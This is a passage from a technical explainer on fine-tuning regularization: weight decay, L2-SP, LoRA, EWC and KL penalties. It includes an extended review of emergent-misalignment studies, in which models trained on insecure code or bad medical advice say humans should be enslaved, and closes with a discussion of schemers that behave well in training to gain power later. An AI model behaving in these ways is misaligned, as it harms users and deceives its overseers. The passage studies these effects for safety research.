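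Depth can also reduce the penalty on a sawtooth, depending on which penalty is used. Weight decay penalizes steep functions less in deep networks. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) study a norm that doubles whenever the function doubles. They prove that ReLU networks of any depth can't oscillate rapidly along any direction if this norm is bounded.

Recurrent networks learn parity easily, since they can store the parity so far and update it with each new bit. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), no one-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length, but a four-layer one can. The task becomes much easier if the transformer outputs the parity after every bit, because each output then depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays constant. Hahn and Rofin found that with this method, the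 loss surface around the solution stayed fairly flat even for inputs of about 300 bits.

Some architectures can count without large weights. A single linear or ReLU unit can add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b, if it carries its value forward with a weight of exactly 1. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) reports that LSTMs rarely saturate their gates in ordinary training, and suggests that this may be why a ReLU network did best in its experiments. Even a low-norm exact solution can be hard to reach, however. With a weight of 0.99, a unit loses half its count in about 70 steps. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) found that trained linear networks with a single unit generally don't meet the conditions for exact counting.

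## Fine-tuning: distance in weights and distance in behavior

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on new data, usually for a narrower task. The pretrained weights already encode useful skills, but ordinary weight decay shrinks them toward zero just as it would random starting weights. This may hardly matter in a short run. With a step size of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps of decay shrink the weights by only 0.1%. Stronger decay or longer training can erase skills that the new data don't use. This is one cause of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

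### Pulling toward the pretrained weights

An obvious remedy is to change the point toward which the weights decay. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, recommend a penalty called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

(α/2) · ‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2) · ‖w_new‖².

Here w⁰ denotes the pretrained weights, and w_new denotes the weights of any new layers, such as an output layer for new classes. The new weights still decay toward zero.

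Suppose the new task's loss is (h/2)(w − w*)² for a single weight w, where w* is the best value and h measures how much the weight matters. Ordinary decay of strength α moves the minimum to hw*/(h + α), and L2-SP moves it to (hw* + αw⁰)/(h + α). If the new task doesn't use the weight, h is zero, so ordinary decay takes the weight to zero while L2-SP leaves it at its pretrained value w⁰.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with both penalties, then tested them again on the task they had learned in pretraining:

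| New task | Accuracy, ordinary decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Drop on old task, ordinary decay | Drop on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

This comparison doesn't show how much of the larger drop comes from decay toward zero, since fine-tuning with no penalty also causes forgetting. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides more direct evidence from networks that learned to reproduce an image and were then fine-tuned on parts of it. Adding an L2 penalty during fine-tuning increased forgetting, probably because the networks could shrink their weights most easily by reproducing the rest of the image less accurately.

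L2-SP helps only if the pretrained weights are near a good solution. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found that L2-SP did worse than ordinary L2 on data sets chosen to be unlike the pretraining images.

The change also gives "simple" a new meaning, because a function's representation cost is now the smallest squared distance from w⁰ to any weights that compute it. The pretrained function has a representation cost of zero, however complicated it is, while a constant function may have a large one.

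A hard limit on the distance is an alternative to a penalty. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, let each layer move freely within a distance γ of its pretrained weights W⁰. After every training step, they pull back any layer that has gone too far:

W ← W⁰ + (W − W⁰) · min(1, γ/‖W − W⁰‖).

For linear models, every such limit is equivalent to a penalty of some strength, but Gouk and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for deep networks. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-101 to recognize types of aircraft, accuracy was 51.8% with no special regularization, 60.2% with L2-SP and 69.6% with a hard limit on the same distance. Limiting the sum of absolute changes in each row of a weight matrix instead gave 72.0%. But on one of the seven data sets, L2-SP did slightly better than both limits.

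*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) attributes L2-SP's weakness to pulling every layer equally strongly toward its pretrained weights. A pull strong enough to stop some layers from drifting keeps others from learning the new task. The paper's method, selective projection decay (SPD), pulls a layer back only when the gradient step on the new task points back toward the pretrained weights.

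### Which features are cheap to reuse

Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights gives some new functions a much smaller penalty than others. In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) derived this penalty for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, whose outgoing weights are reset before fine-tuning. We assume they are reset to zero.

Suppose a neuron's pretrained incoming weights have length a, and the new function needs a neuron of strength m, meaning that its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weights is m. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the old and new incoming weights. If the new incoming weights have length u, the squared distance moved is

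u² + a² − 2auρ + m²/u².

The first three terms are the squared change in the incoming weights, and the last is the squared outgoing weight. For m = 1, the smallest values over u are:

| Pretrained length a | Same direction | Cosine 0.9 | Right angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unused neuron) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.84 | 11 |

Reusing an existing feature takes a smaller change in weights than building a new one from an unused neuron, and a much smaller change if the feature is strong. However, changing a strong feature's direction even slightly takes almost as large a change as building a new feature. Consistent with this, Lippl and Lindsey found that pretraining on similar but not identical features reduced the number of examples needed for the new task, except when the pretrained features were much stronger than the new ones.

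A new feature adds an l1 penalty of 2m, so fine-tuning should learn few of them. Reusing a strong feature adds a squared penalty of about m²/a², which favors small contributions from many existing features. Lippl and Lindsey found an intermediate range in which fine-tuning favors a small subset of the pretrained features. They call this nested feature selection.

They also proved an exact trade-off between sparsity and reuse. When the outgoing weights are reset to zero, it follows from scaling. Multiplying m and a² by the same factor multiplies the optimal weights by the square root of that factor and the cost by the factor itself. So if a 1% increase in m raises the cost by about p%, a 1% increase in a² changes it by about (1 − p)%. A cost that behaves like an l1 penalty (p = 1) doesn't depend on the pretrained strength, and one that behaves like a squared penalty (p = 2) is inversely proportional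 to a².

To test the theory in a deep network, Lippl and Lindsey pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 categories of images and fine-tuned it to distinguish two others. Multiplying the pretrained weights by a factor below one before fine-tuning improved accuracy, and the resulting representations had fewer dimensions, nearly all inherited from pretraining. Vision transformers showed the same pattern without rescaling, and rescaling made them worse. Shrinking weights that feed into normalization layers also raises their effective learning rate, which could also explain the ResNet result. But *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) finds a related effect in diagonal linear networks, which have no normalization. In these networks, a smaller starting scale in the earlier layers lets the network both reuse and refine its features. Stronger weight decay in pretraining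 also helped later fine-tuning in Han and colleagues' language models, though nobody has shown that the reason is the same.

Fine-tuning can learn new features even if it favors reusing existing ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add one missing neuron using a number of examples proportional to the network's number of inputs. Learning the same function from scratch takes more examples the more features the function has. But if pretraining has produced a strong feature for a proxy and none for the intended rule, the preference for reuse can make the proxy easier to learn.

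### Weight decay on a LoRA adapter

LoRA freezes a pretrained matrix W⁰ and learns an update Δ = BA, where B and A are thin matrices that limit the rank of Δ to a small r. Weight decay then shrinks B and A instead of W⁰. If either reaches zero, so does Δ, and the layer's weights return to W⁰. Weight decay in LoRA therefore pulls the network toward the pretrained model, whereas in full fine-tuning it pulls the weights toward zero.

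It also penalizes a different norm. As in a two-layer linear network, the smallest value of ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) among all pairs with BA = Δ is the nuclear norm of Δ, σ₁ + σ₂ + …. Grouping all pairs that give the same update, we get

min over A, B of [Loss(W⁰ + BA) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)]
= min over Δ of rank at most r of [Loss(W⁰ + Δ) + λ(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)].

Weight decay on both factors is therefore a nuclear norm penalty on the update, as *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) also notes. L2-SP on the full matrix would instead penalize the sum of the squared singular values. That sum is 4 both for an update with a single singular value of 2 and for one with four singular values of 1, so L2-SP would penalize them equally. But their nuclear norms are 2 and 4, so decay on a LoRA adapter favors the first update, which acts in one direction.

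This equivalence holds only for the factors that minimize the penalty for a given update, and the factors may be far from that minimum during training. *GPart* (2026) points out that the penalty is only an upper bound on the update's Euclidean length. It also bounds the nuclear norm from above, but *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) found that this bound was tight throughout the training of an image classifier with factorized layers. In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025), stronger decay during LoRA fine-tuning of GPT-2 lowered the ratio of the update's nuclear norm to its Euclidean length, which means that fewer directions dominated the update.

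Optimizers such as AdamW multiply each LoRA factor by 1 − ηλ at every step. This multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)², so it shrinks about twice as fast as a full matrix would with the same learning rate η and weight decay λ. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each factor by the square root of 1 − ηλ. Researchers can also penalize or compare the norms of LoRA updates directly, as in an experiment on narrow and general misalignment.

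### When the two distances disagree

All these methods measure how far the weights have moved, which can differ greatly from how much the function has changed. For the neuron v · max(0, wx), moving (v, w) from (1, 1) to (0.1, 10) covers a distance of 9.04 but leaves the function unchanged, because the product vw is still 1. Moving from (100, 0.01) to (100, 0.11) covers a distance of only 0.1 but multiplies the output by 11.

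The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both compute max(0, x), but doubling the output requires moving a distance of at least 0.59 from the first and only about 0.01 from the second. The distance to another function therefore depends on which weights compute the current one.

In general, moving v and w a total distance δ changes their product by at most

δ · √(v² + w²) + δ²/2.

For δ = 0.1, that is about 0.15 at (1, 1) and 10 at (100, 0.01). Weight distance therefore limits changes in behavior more reliably when the weights are small and balanced, as weight decay tends to make them. A small change in behavior does not imply a small change in weights, since a large move in the weights may have no effect.

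Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, compared distance in weight space with distance in function space for image classifiers. They defined the squared distance between functions f and g as the average of |f(x) − g(x)|² over inputs drawn from the data. A few hundred examples were generally enough to estimate it within a few percent. Three networks with different random starting weights kept moving further apart in weight space, but early in training they followed almost the same path in function space. For most of training, the passes through the data that moved the weights further tended to change the function less.

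Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, tries to correct for such differences by giving each weight its own penalty:

(λ/2) · [F₁(θ₁ − θ₁,old)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂,old)² + …].

The factor Fᵢ, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to weight i. It is the squared derivative of an output's log-probability with respect to weight i, averaged over inputs from the old task and outputs drawn from the model.

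For the single neuron, suppose the only input is x = 1 and the output has Gaussian noise of variance 1. Then F is w² for the weight v, and v² for the weight w. With λ = 1, the penalty for the short move from (100, 0.01) is ½ · 100² · 0.1² = 50, which is half the squared change in the output. The penalty for the long move from (1, 1) is ½(0.9² + 9²) ≈ 41, although the output stays the same. EWC penalizes each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the two changes cancelling.

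In Li and colleagues' experiments, Fisher weighting reduced the drop on the old tasks by 0.4 to 0.6 points more than L2-SP did, but didn't improve accuracy on the new ones. Stronger EWC penalties can also limit learning. In *GAIN* (2026), strengthening the EWC penalty on a LoRA adapter for GPT-2 reduced both forgetting and adaptation to the new text.

### Penalizing changes in behavior

A more direct approach is to penalize changes in the output. Benjamin and colleagues stored 1,024 examples from earlier tasks, together with the network's outputs on them, and penalized the distance between its old and new outputs. The network learned eight versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. It stayed more accurate on the first version with this penalty than with EWC or with ordinary retraining on the same stored examples. Synaptic Intelligence, which like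 EWC penalizes changes in individual weights, did better still.

For language models, the usual choice is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. If π₀ is the reference model and π the model in training, the penalty is β times the average over inputs x of

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = the sum over outputs y of π₀(y|x) · ln[π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)].

If π₀ gives two answers a probability of 50% each and π gives them 90% and 10%, the forward KL divergence is about 0.51. It is large when the new model rarely gives answers that the old one often gave. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is large when the new model often gives answers that the old one rarely gave.

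Penalties on behavior constrain the function only on the sampled inputs, which is a serious weakness. If every sampled x is below 5, adding 1,000 · max(0, x − 5) to a model's output leaves the penalty at zero. A penalty on weight distance would still discourage this change, because making the change requires altering some weights.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a small KL divergence on the old task's inputs limits how much performance on that task can fall. Penalizing the divergence on the new task's inputs gives this protection only if they are similar enough to the old task's inputs.

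Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, compared several of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned on a million Spanish and English sentence pairs. They measured general abilities such as math and coding, and also whether the model still followed instructions about a translation's formality, grammatical gender and length:

| Method | General abilities | Translation instructions |
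|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| KL penalty on the translation inputs | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| LoRA | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| SPD | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| EWC, with F from general instruction data | 65.1 | 35.3 |

Translation quality was almost the same with every method. The KL penalty preserved little because it placed no constraint on other kinds of prompts. EWC, which penalizes weights using factors from general instruction data, preserved general abilities best. The inputs a method uses may therefore matter more than whether it penalizes weights or outputs.

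EWC didn't adequately protect the translation instructions even when Scholz and colleagues computed its factors from examples of them, and the score was still only 34.8. They tentatively suggest that learning to translate keeps changing the weights these instructions depend on. Adding such examples to the training data raised the score to 67.0 when the test used the same prompts as training, but with different prompts it was 33.7.

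### KL as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked which measure of change best predicts forgetting. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many output distributions were equally good. Some networks learned from fixed labels (supervised fine-tuning), and others through reinforcement learning that rewarded any correct answer.

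The forward KL from the original model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing pictures. Reverse KL explained 93%. Measures of weight change did much worse:

- 34% for the sum of absolute changes,
- 58% for the squared distance with Fisher weights, and
- 58% for the largest singular value of the change.

Large changes in the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot, as we would expect from the single neuron. The poor result for Fisher weights is consistent with EWC's success as a penalty, because the Fisher approximation is accurate only for small changes and a penalty keeps the changes small.

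In language models and a robot controller, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on the new task. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own answers. Suppose any even digit is a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and the original model answers 4 with probability 60%, 8 with probability 20%, and odd digits otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers gives 75% for 4 and 25% for 8, which is the fully correct distribution closest to the original in reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such solution. Supervised labels might instead require the answer 0 every time. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the KL caused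 even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The relationship between KL and forgetting is weaker in larger models. KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' language model experiments. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation across models, methods and data sets was 0.52, so KL explained about 27% of the variation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found no consistent advantage to using the learner's own answers when one model learned to imitate another. The learning rate had much more influence on forgetting.

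Even if KL on the new task predicts forgetting well, penalizing it may do little to prevent forgetting. When training doesn't restrict this KL, it may reflect how much the model has changed in general. A penalty can reduce KL on the new task's inputs while behavior on other inputs continues to change, which may be why the KL penalty preserved so little in Scholz and colleagues' translation models.

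## A measured case: narrow and general misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that humans should be enslaved, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A narrow rule (write insecure code) and a general one (behave badly everywhere) both fit the training data, so researchers can compare how large a weight change each rule requires.

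The usual test asks eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. After training on insecure code, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. But in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley's team selected the eight questions afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

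### Forcing the narrow solution

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions for medical advice. The figures below come from that account, which reaches the same main conclusions as the paper they published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice that GPT-4o had written. This produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, they added a KL penalty and minimized

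loss on the bad medical advice + β · (KL divergence from the original model on other topics).

For the second term, GPT-4o turned the medical examples into similar ones about other topics, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. The penalty keeps the model's probabilities for these answers close to their original values.

They trained three kinds of update with and without the penalty, all at layer 24 of the model's 48. One was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the representation of every token. The other two were LoRA adapters, one of rank 1 and one of rank 32.

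| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| One part bad advice to 12 parts good advice on other topics | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

Mixing good advice on other topics into the training data didn't produce a useful narrow solution. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. With a much smaller share, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

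A model trained with a weak KL penalty could still learn the general solution without showing it. Some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until Soligo and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned weights. Scaling no longer had this effect when the penalty was stronger, and they used the models trained that way as the narrow solutions in the comparison.

### Lower loss at a smaller norm

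To compare efficiency, they scaled each update by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each resulting norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions. This measure resembles circuit efficiency in the grokking experiments, but uses training loss instead of logit size.

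If the general solution has a lower loss than the narrow one at every norm, a penalty on the norm favors the general solution, however strong the penalty is. This is because, when both solutions are scaled to the norm that minimizes the narrow one's penalized loss, they have the same penalty and the general solution has the lower loss.

Soligo and colleagues also tested how well each solution tolerates noise. They replaced an update x with

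√(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y,

where y is at right angles to x. If x and y have the same length, the new update does too, so only its direction changes. At ε = 0.6, for example, it keeps 80% of the original update. For all three kinds of update, noise increased the loss faster in the narrow solution than in the general one.

Finally, they removed the KL penalty and continued training the narrow solutions on bad medical advice. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters reverted to the general solution. Training without the penalty therefore leads away from the narrow solution even when it starts there.

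None of this shows that weight decay selects the general solution. Gradient descent would favor it without any penalty on the weights, because its training loss is lower. The difference in loss is also partly a result of the experiment's design. The narrow solution minimizes the loss plus a KL penalty, so it can't have a lower loss than the best solution without that penalty. The results on norm and noise are more informative, because they don't follow automatically from adding the penalty.

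The general solution also changed the model's behavior more than the narrow one did. Even on medical questions, its KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large. So in this case, penalizing changes in behavior during fine-tuning favors narrow misalignment, even though penalizing the size of the update favors general misalignment.

### Why a condition costs extra

The narrow solution has to give bad advice only when a question is medical. Its loss may be higher because it sometimes fails to recognize a medical question, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes assigning a very low probability to a training answer, even if this happens rarely. Suppose the general solution gives every bad answer in the training data a probability of 90%. The narrow solution gives most of them 95%, but it fails to recognize 2% of the questions as medical and gives those bad answers a probability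 of only 0.1%. Its average probability for the bad answers is higher, at 93%, but its loss is 0.98 · 0.051 + 0.02 · 6.9 ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.11 for the general solution.

This can't be the whole explanation. Language models are good at recognizing medical questions, and a model could treat doubtful cases as medical. That would spread bad advice to questions about dentistry or diet, but it wouldn't make the model say that humans should be enslaved.

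Another explanation is that pretraining has already made the general trait cheap. Suppose the logit for a bad answer is

a · u + b · v · m,

where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The number a is the strength of an existing feature for bad behavior in general, and b is the strength of one for bad medical advice. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights u and v, which start at zero. All the training questions are medical, so any u and v with a · u + b · v = 10 fit equally well. If the general feature is three times as strong, with a = 3 and b = 1, the options include:

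| Solution | u | v | Squared norm | Logit on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Entirely general | 3.33 | 0 | 11.1 | 10 |
| Smallest norm | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The smallest update carries 90% of the effect over to other topics, compared with 50% if the two features were equally strong. Lippl and Lindsey derived the same preference for strong existing features for fine-tuning.

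There is some evidence for such a feature. According to the published version of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the general solution has more influence than the narrow one on the model's predictions for pretraining text. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that a direction associated with misaligned answers was already detectable in a Qwen2.5 model before any post-training. Pretraining might create such a feature because people and characters who behave badly in one way often behave badly in others, so a single feature helps predict a lot of text. Soligo and colleagues didn't test this by varying the pretraining data.

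### Do low-rank adapters force the broad solution?

Most experiments on emergent misalignment use LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank weight updates. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post for the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Cundy (2025) suggests that this constraint causes the misalignment. A low-rank update has little capacity to add a new skill, so it may instead strengthen an existing trait that produces insecure code. If so, the model should change little at very low ranks and learn the skill at high ranks, and misalignment should be most common in between.

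Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512. Misalignment did peak, at a rank of about 50, but only around 2% of answers were misaligned, and two of the questions accounted for most of the effect. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts none.

Drake and Eberstadt found a clearer effect in the general-purpose version of the model. On insecure code, 10.4% of answers were misaligned at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. This supports the idea that a tight constraint favors the broad solution, although misalignment was highest at the lowest rank, not at a middle one.

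Full fine-tuning, which doesn't restrict updates to low rank, can also cause general misalignment. When the same model was fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. OpenAI researchers also found emergent misalignment after full fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment didn't peak at low ranks. The effect of rank therefore depends on the model and the data.

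Drake and Eberstadt also tested the effect of the norm directly. They repeated full fine-tuning on insecure code with an L2-SP penalty, which pulls the weights toward their pretrained values. Even a strong penalty didn't make the model switch to the general solution, as it might have if that solution needed a smaller update. As the penalty increased, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, while misaligned answers stayed rare, at 0.1% without the penalty and 1.1% at its strongest. They conclude that the structure of the update matters here and its norm doesn't.

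That conclusion may be too strong. The test used a single random seed, and at its strongest the L2-SP penalty stopped the model from learning the task, so that setting can't be used to compare two solutions that fit the data. L2-SP also doesn't favor low-rank updates, so we can't infer from this experiment what weight decay on a LoRA adapter would do.

Blocking the general solution can also backfire. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned direction during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, apparently because training overcompensated. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% by preventing fine-tuning from strengthening a small set of features, but the misalignment returned after enough further training, possibly through other features or layers.

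### When training does learn a condition

Through ordinary training, a model can learn to behave differently under a particular condition if that fits the training data better. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned. But when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%.

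These models needed no KL penalty to learn a condition for bad behavior, whereas mixing in good advice failed for Soligo and colleagues. A likely reason is that code and conversation look very different, which makes the condition easy to represent, while medical and financial advice look much alike. The models are still not narrowly misaligned, since prompts that resemble code trigger many kinds of bad behavior.

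Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, using rank-32 LoRA, and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. This timing is harder to explain, because if the general solution is easier, we might expect training to find it first.

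Grokking shows that a more efficient solution can be slower to learn. But weight decay probably can't explain the delay here, because these runs lasted only about 40 steps, too few for typical decay to shrink the weights noticeably. The training loss is a more likely cause, if the general solution can reduce it further after the model has learned most of the task.

### What the critics dispute

Several papers from 2026 question the robustness of emergent misalignment and the explanations for it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and at first a few dozen safe examples seemed to remove it and protect the model from further risky advice. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and the protection largely disappeared when the lengths were matched. They also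 found no sudden change in the LoRA weights that reliably coincided with the misalignment. They didn't compare the norms of narrow and general solutions. Answer length seems to be less of a concern for the reversion experiment, which used the same kind of bad medical advice before and after the penalty was removed.

A more basic objection is that there may be no single general solution. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the best predictor of misalignment on a prompt was how close the prompt's activations in the original model were to those of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73. Models instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil character.

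Li and colleagues also dispute that different kinds of bad data produce the same internal direction. Soligo and colleagues had found very similar directions across data sets, with cosines above 0.8. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but about zero between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

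These findings are compatible with a preference for small updates. In a linear model, the smallest update that fits the training data changes the output on a new prompt only through features that prompt shares with the training prompts, so outputs change little when there is little overlap. "General" misalignment could then be a matter of degree, with the effects of training on bad medical advice spreading more easily to financial questions than to code. But Li and colleagues didn't measure norms, so this is only one possible reading.

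In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support for Soligo and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with many learning rate schedules and looked for runs that fit the data at least as well as others but were better aligned on other questions. On the larger question sets, the biggest alignment difference they found between such runs was only about 4 points out of 100. Varying the schedule didn't uncover a narrow solution, though it may be too weak a change to find one.

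Harmful data may not be necessary either. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers study misalignment, reports that fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of coherent answers misaligned. If a general feature for bad behavior explains this result, that feature would have to cover harmless tastes too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of bad behavior and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. They consider it an open question why narrow training has such broad effects.

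### The norm of an update

The norms in this comparison measure how far fine-tuning moved a model, not the size of its weights. A small update means that a generally misaligned model is close to the pretrained one, but it could still have a high representation cost R, because R also includes the weights learned in pretraining. R wouldn't include the steering vector at all, because a fixed vector added at one layer acts as a bias, and R excludes biases under that convention.

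The norms were also measured only for the solutions that training found. The KL penalty doesn't minimize the norm, so a smaller narrow update might exist. One could look for it by adding a norm penalty to the KL penalty and comparing the smallest updates that produce equally bad medical advice with and without general misalignment.

No theorem yet predicts which trait a given model will learn easily. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalize. Drake and Eberstadt made some progress by measuring how strongly the training loss depends on the misaligned direction. This measure ranked all four data sets they tried in the same order as their misalignment rates, from insecure code (lowest) to bad medical advice (highest). But they took these measurements after fine-tuning,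 in one family of models. The distance that Li and colleagues use can be measured before fine-tuning, but it predicts which prompts will bring out a trait, not which trait the model will learn.

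## Are intended goals cheaper than proxies?

The medical-advice experiments compare two traits in one model. To compare goals in general, we must consider every input, because the representation cost R depends on the whole function, not just its behavior in training. Let f be the function a model computes if it pursues the intended objective, and g the function it computes if it pursues a proxy. We want to know which has the smaller R when both fit the training data equally well. R can't distinguish two motives that lead to the same output on every input, because they give the same function.

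### How far apart the costs can be

Two rules that Ongie and Parhi prove for ReLU networks limit the gap. R is subadditive, so writing f as g + (f − g) gives

R(f) ≤ R(g) + R(f − g).

Swapping f and g gives R(g) ≤ R(f) + R(g − f). By the scaling rule, changing a function's sign doesn't change its cost, so R(g − f) = R(f − g) and

|R(f) − R(g)| ≤ R(f − g).

R(f) and R(g) can therefore differ by at most R(f − g), where f − g is the difference between the two goals' outputs. Suppose both outputs contain a shared part with R = 500, to which f adds a part with R = 3 and g adds a part with R = 5. The shared part cancels in f − g, so R(f − g) is at most 8, and R(f) and R(g) are within 8 of each other.

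Sharing machinery doesn't always make the difference cheap. Suppose two maze agents use the same route planner, one to reach some cheese and the other to reach a corner. The difference between their moves depends on both routes, so computing it still takes a planner, and the bound may be too loose to be useful. Comparing weights directly works better here. If the cheapest corner-seeking network also represents the cheese, and changing a few weights would redirect the planner to it, then

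R(f) ≤ R(g) + (squared size of the new weights − squared size of the old ones)/L.

An agent that always heads for the corner doesn't need a representation of cheese, and weight decay tends to remove representations that don't help reduce the training loss.

R(f − g) is also large if f − g switches on sharply. By the slope bound, a function whose output changes by 1 over an input distance of 0.01 has an R of at least 100^(2/L), which is 100 with two layers, 10 with four and 1.2 with 50. A large R(f − g) allows a large gap between R(f) and R(g) but doesn't determine which is smaller.

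When the training losses are exactly equal, even a tiny difference in weight penalty decides which function is the global minimum. Otherwise, a difference in training loss can easily outweigh it. With λ = 0.0001, a proxy whose penalty is lower by 8 before multiplying by λ has an advantage of only 0.0008. If the proxy gets one training example in a thousand wrong, with an extra loss of 4 each time, its average training loss rises by 0.004.

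### The cost of pointing at a concept

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses whether training would produce schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power for some other goal later. Many long-term goals could motivate this, so training could give a schemer whichever is simplest, whereas a non-schemer needs a more specific goal. Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals than non-schemers, but that the advantage may be very small.

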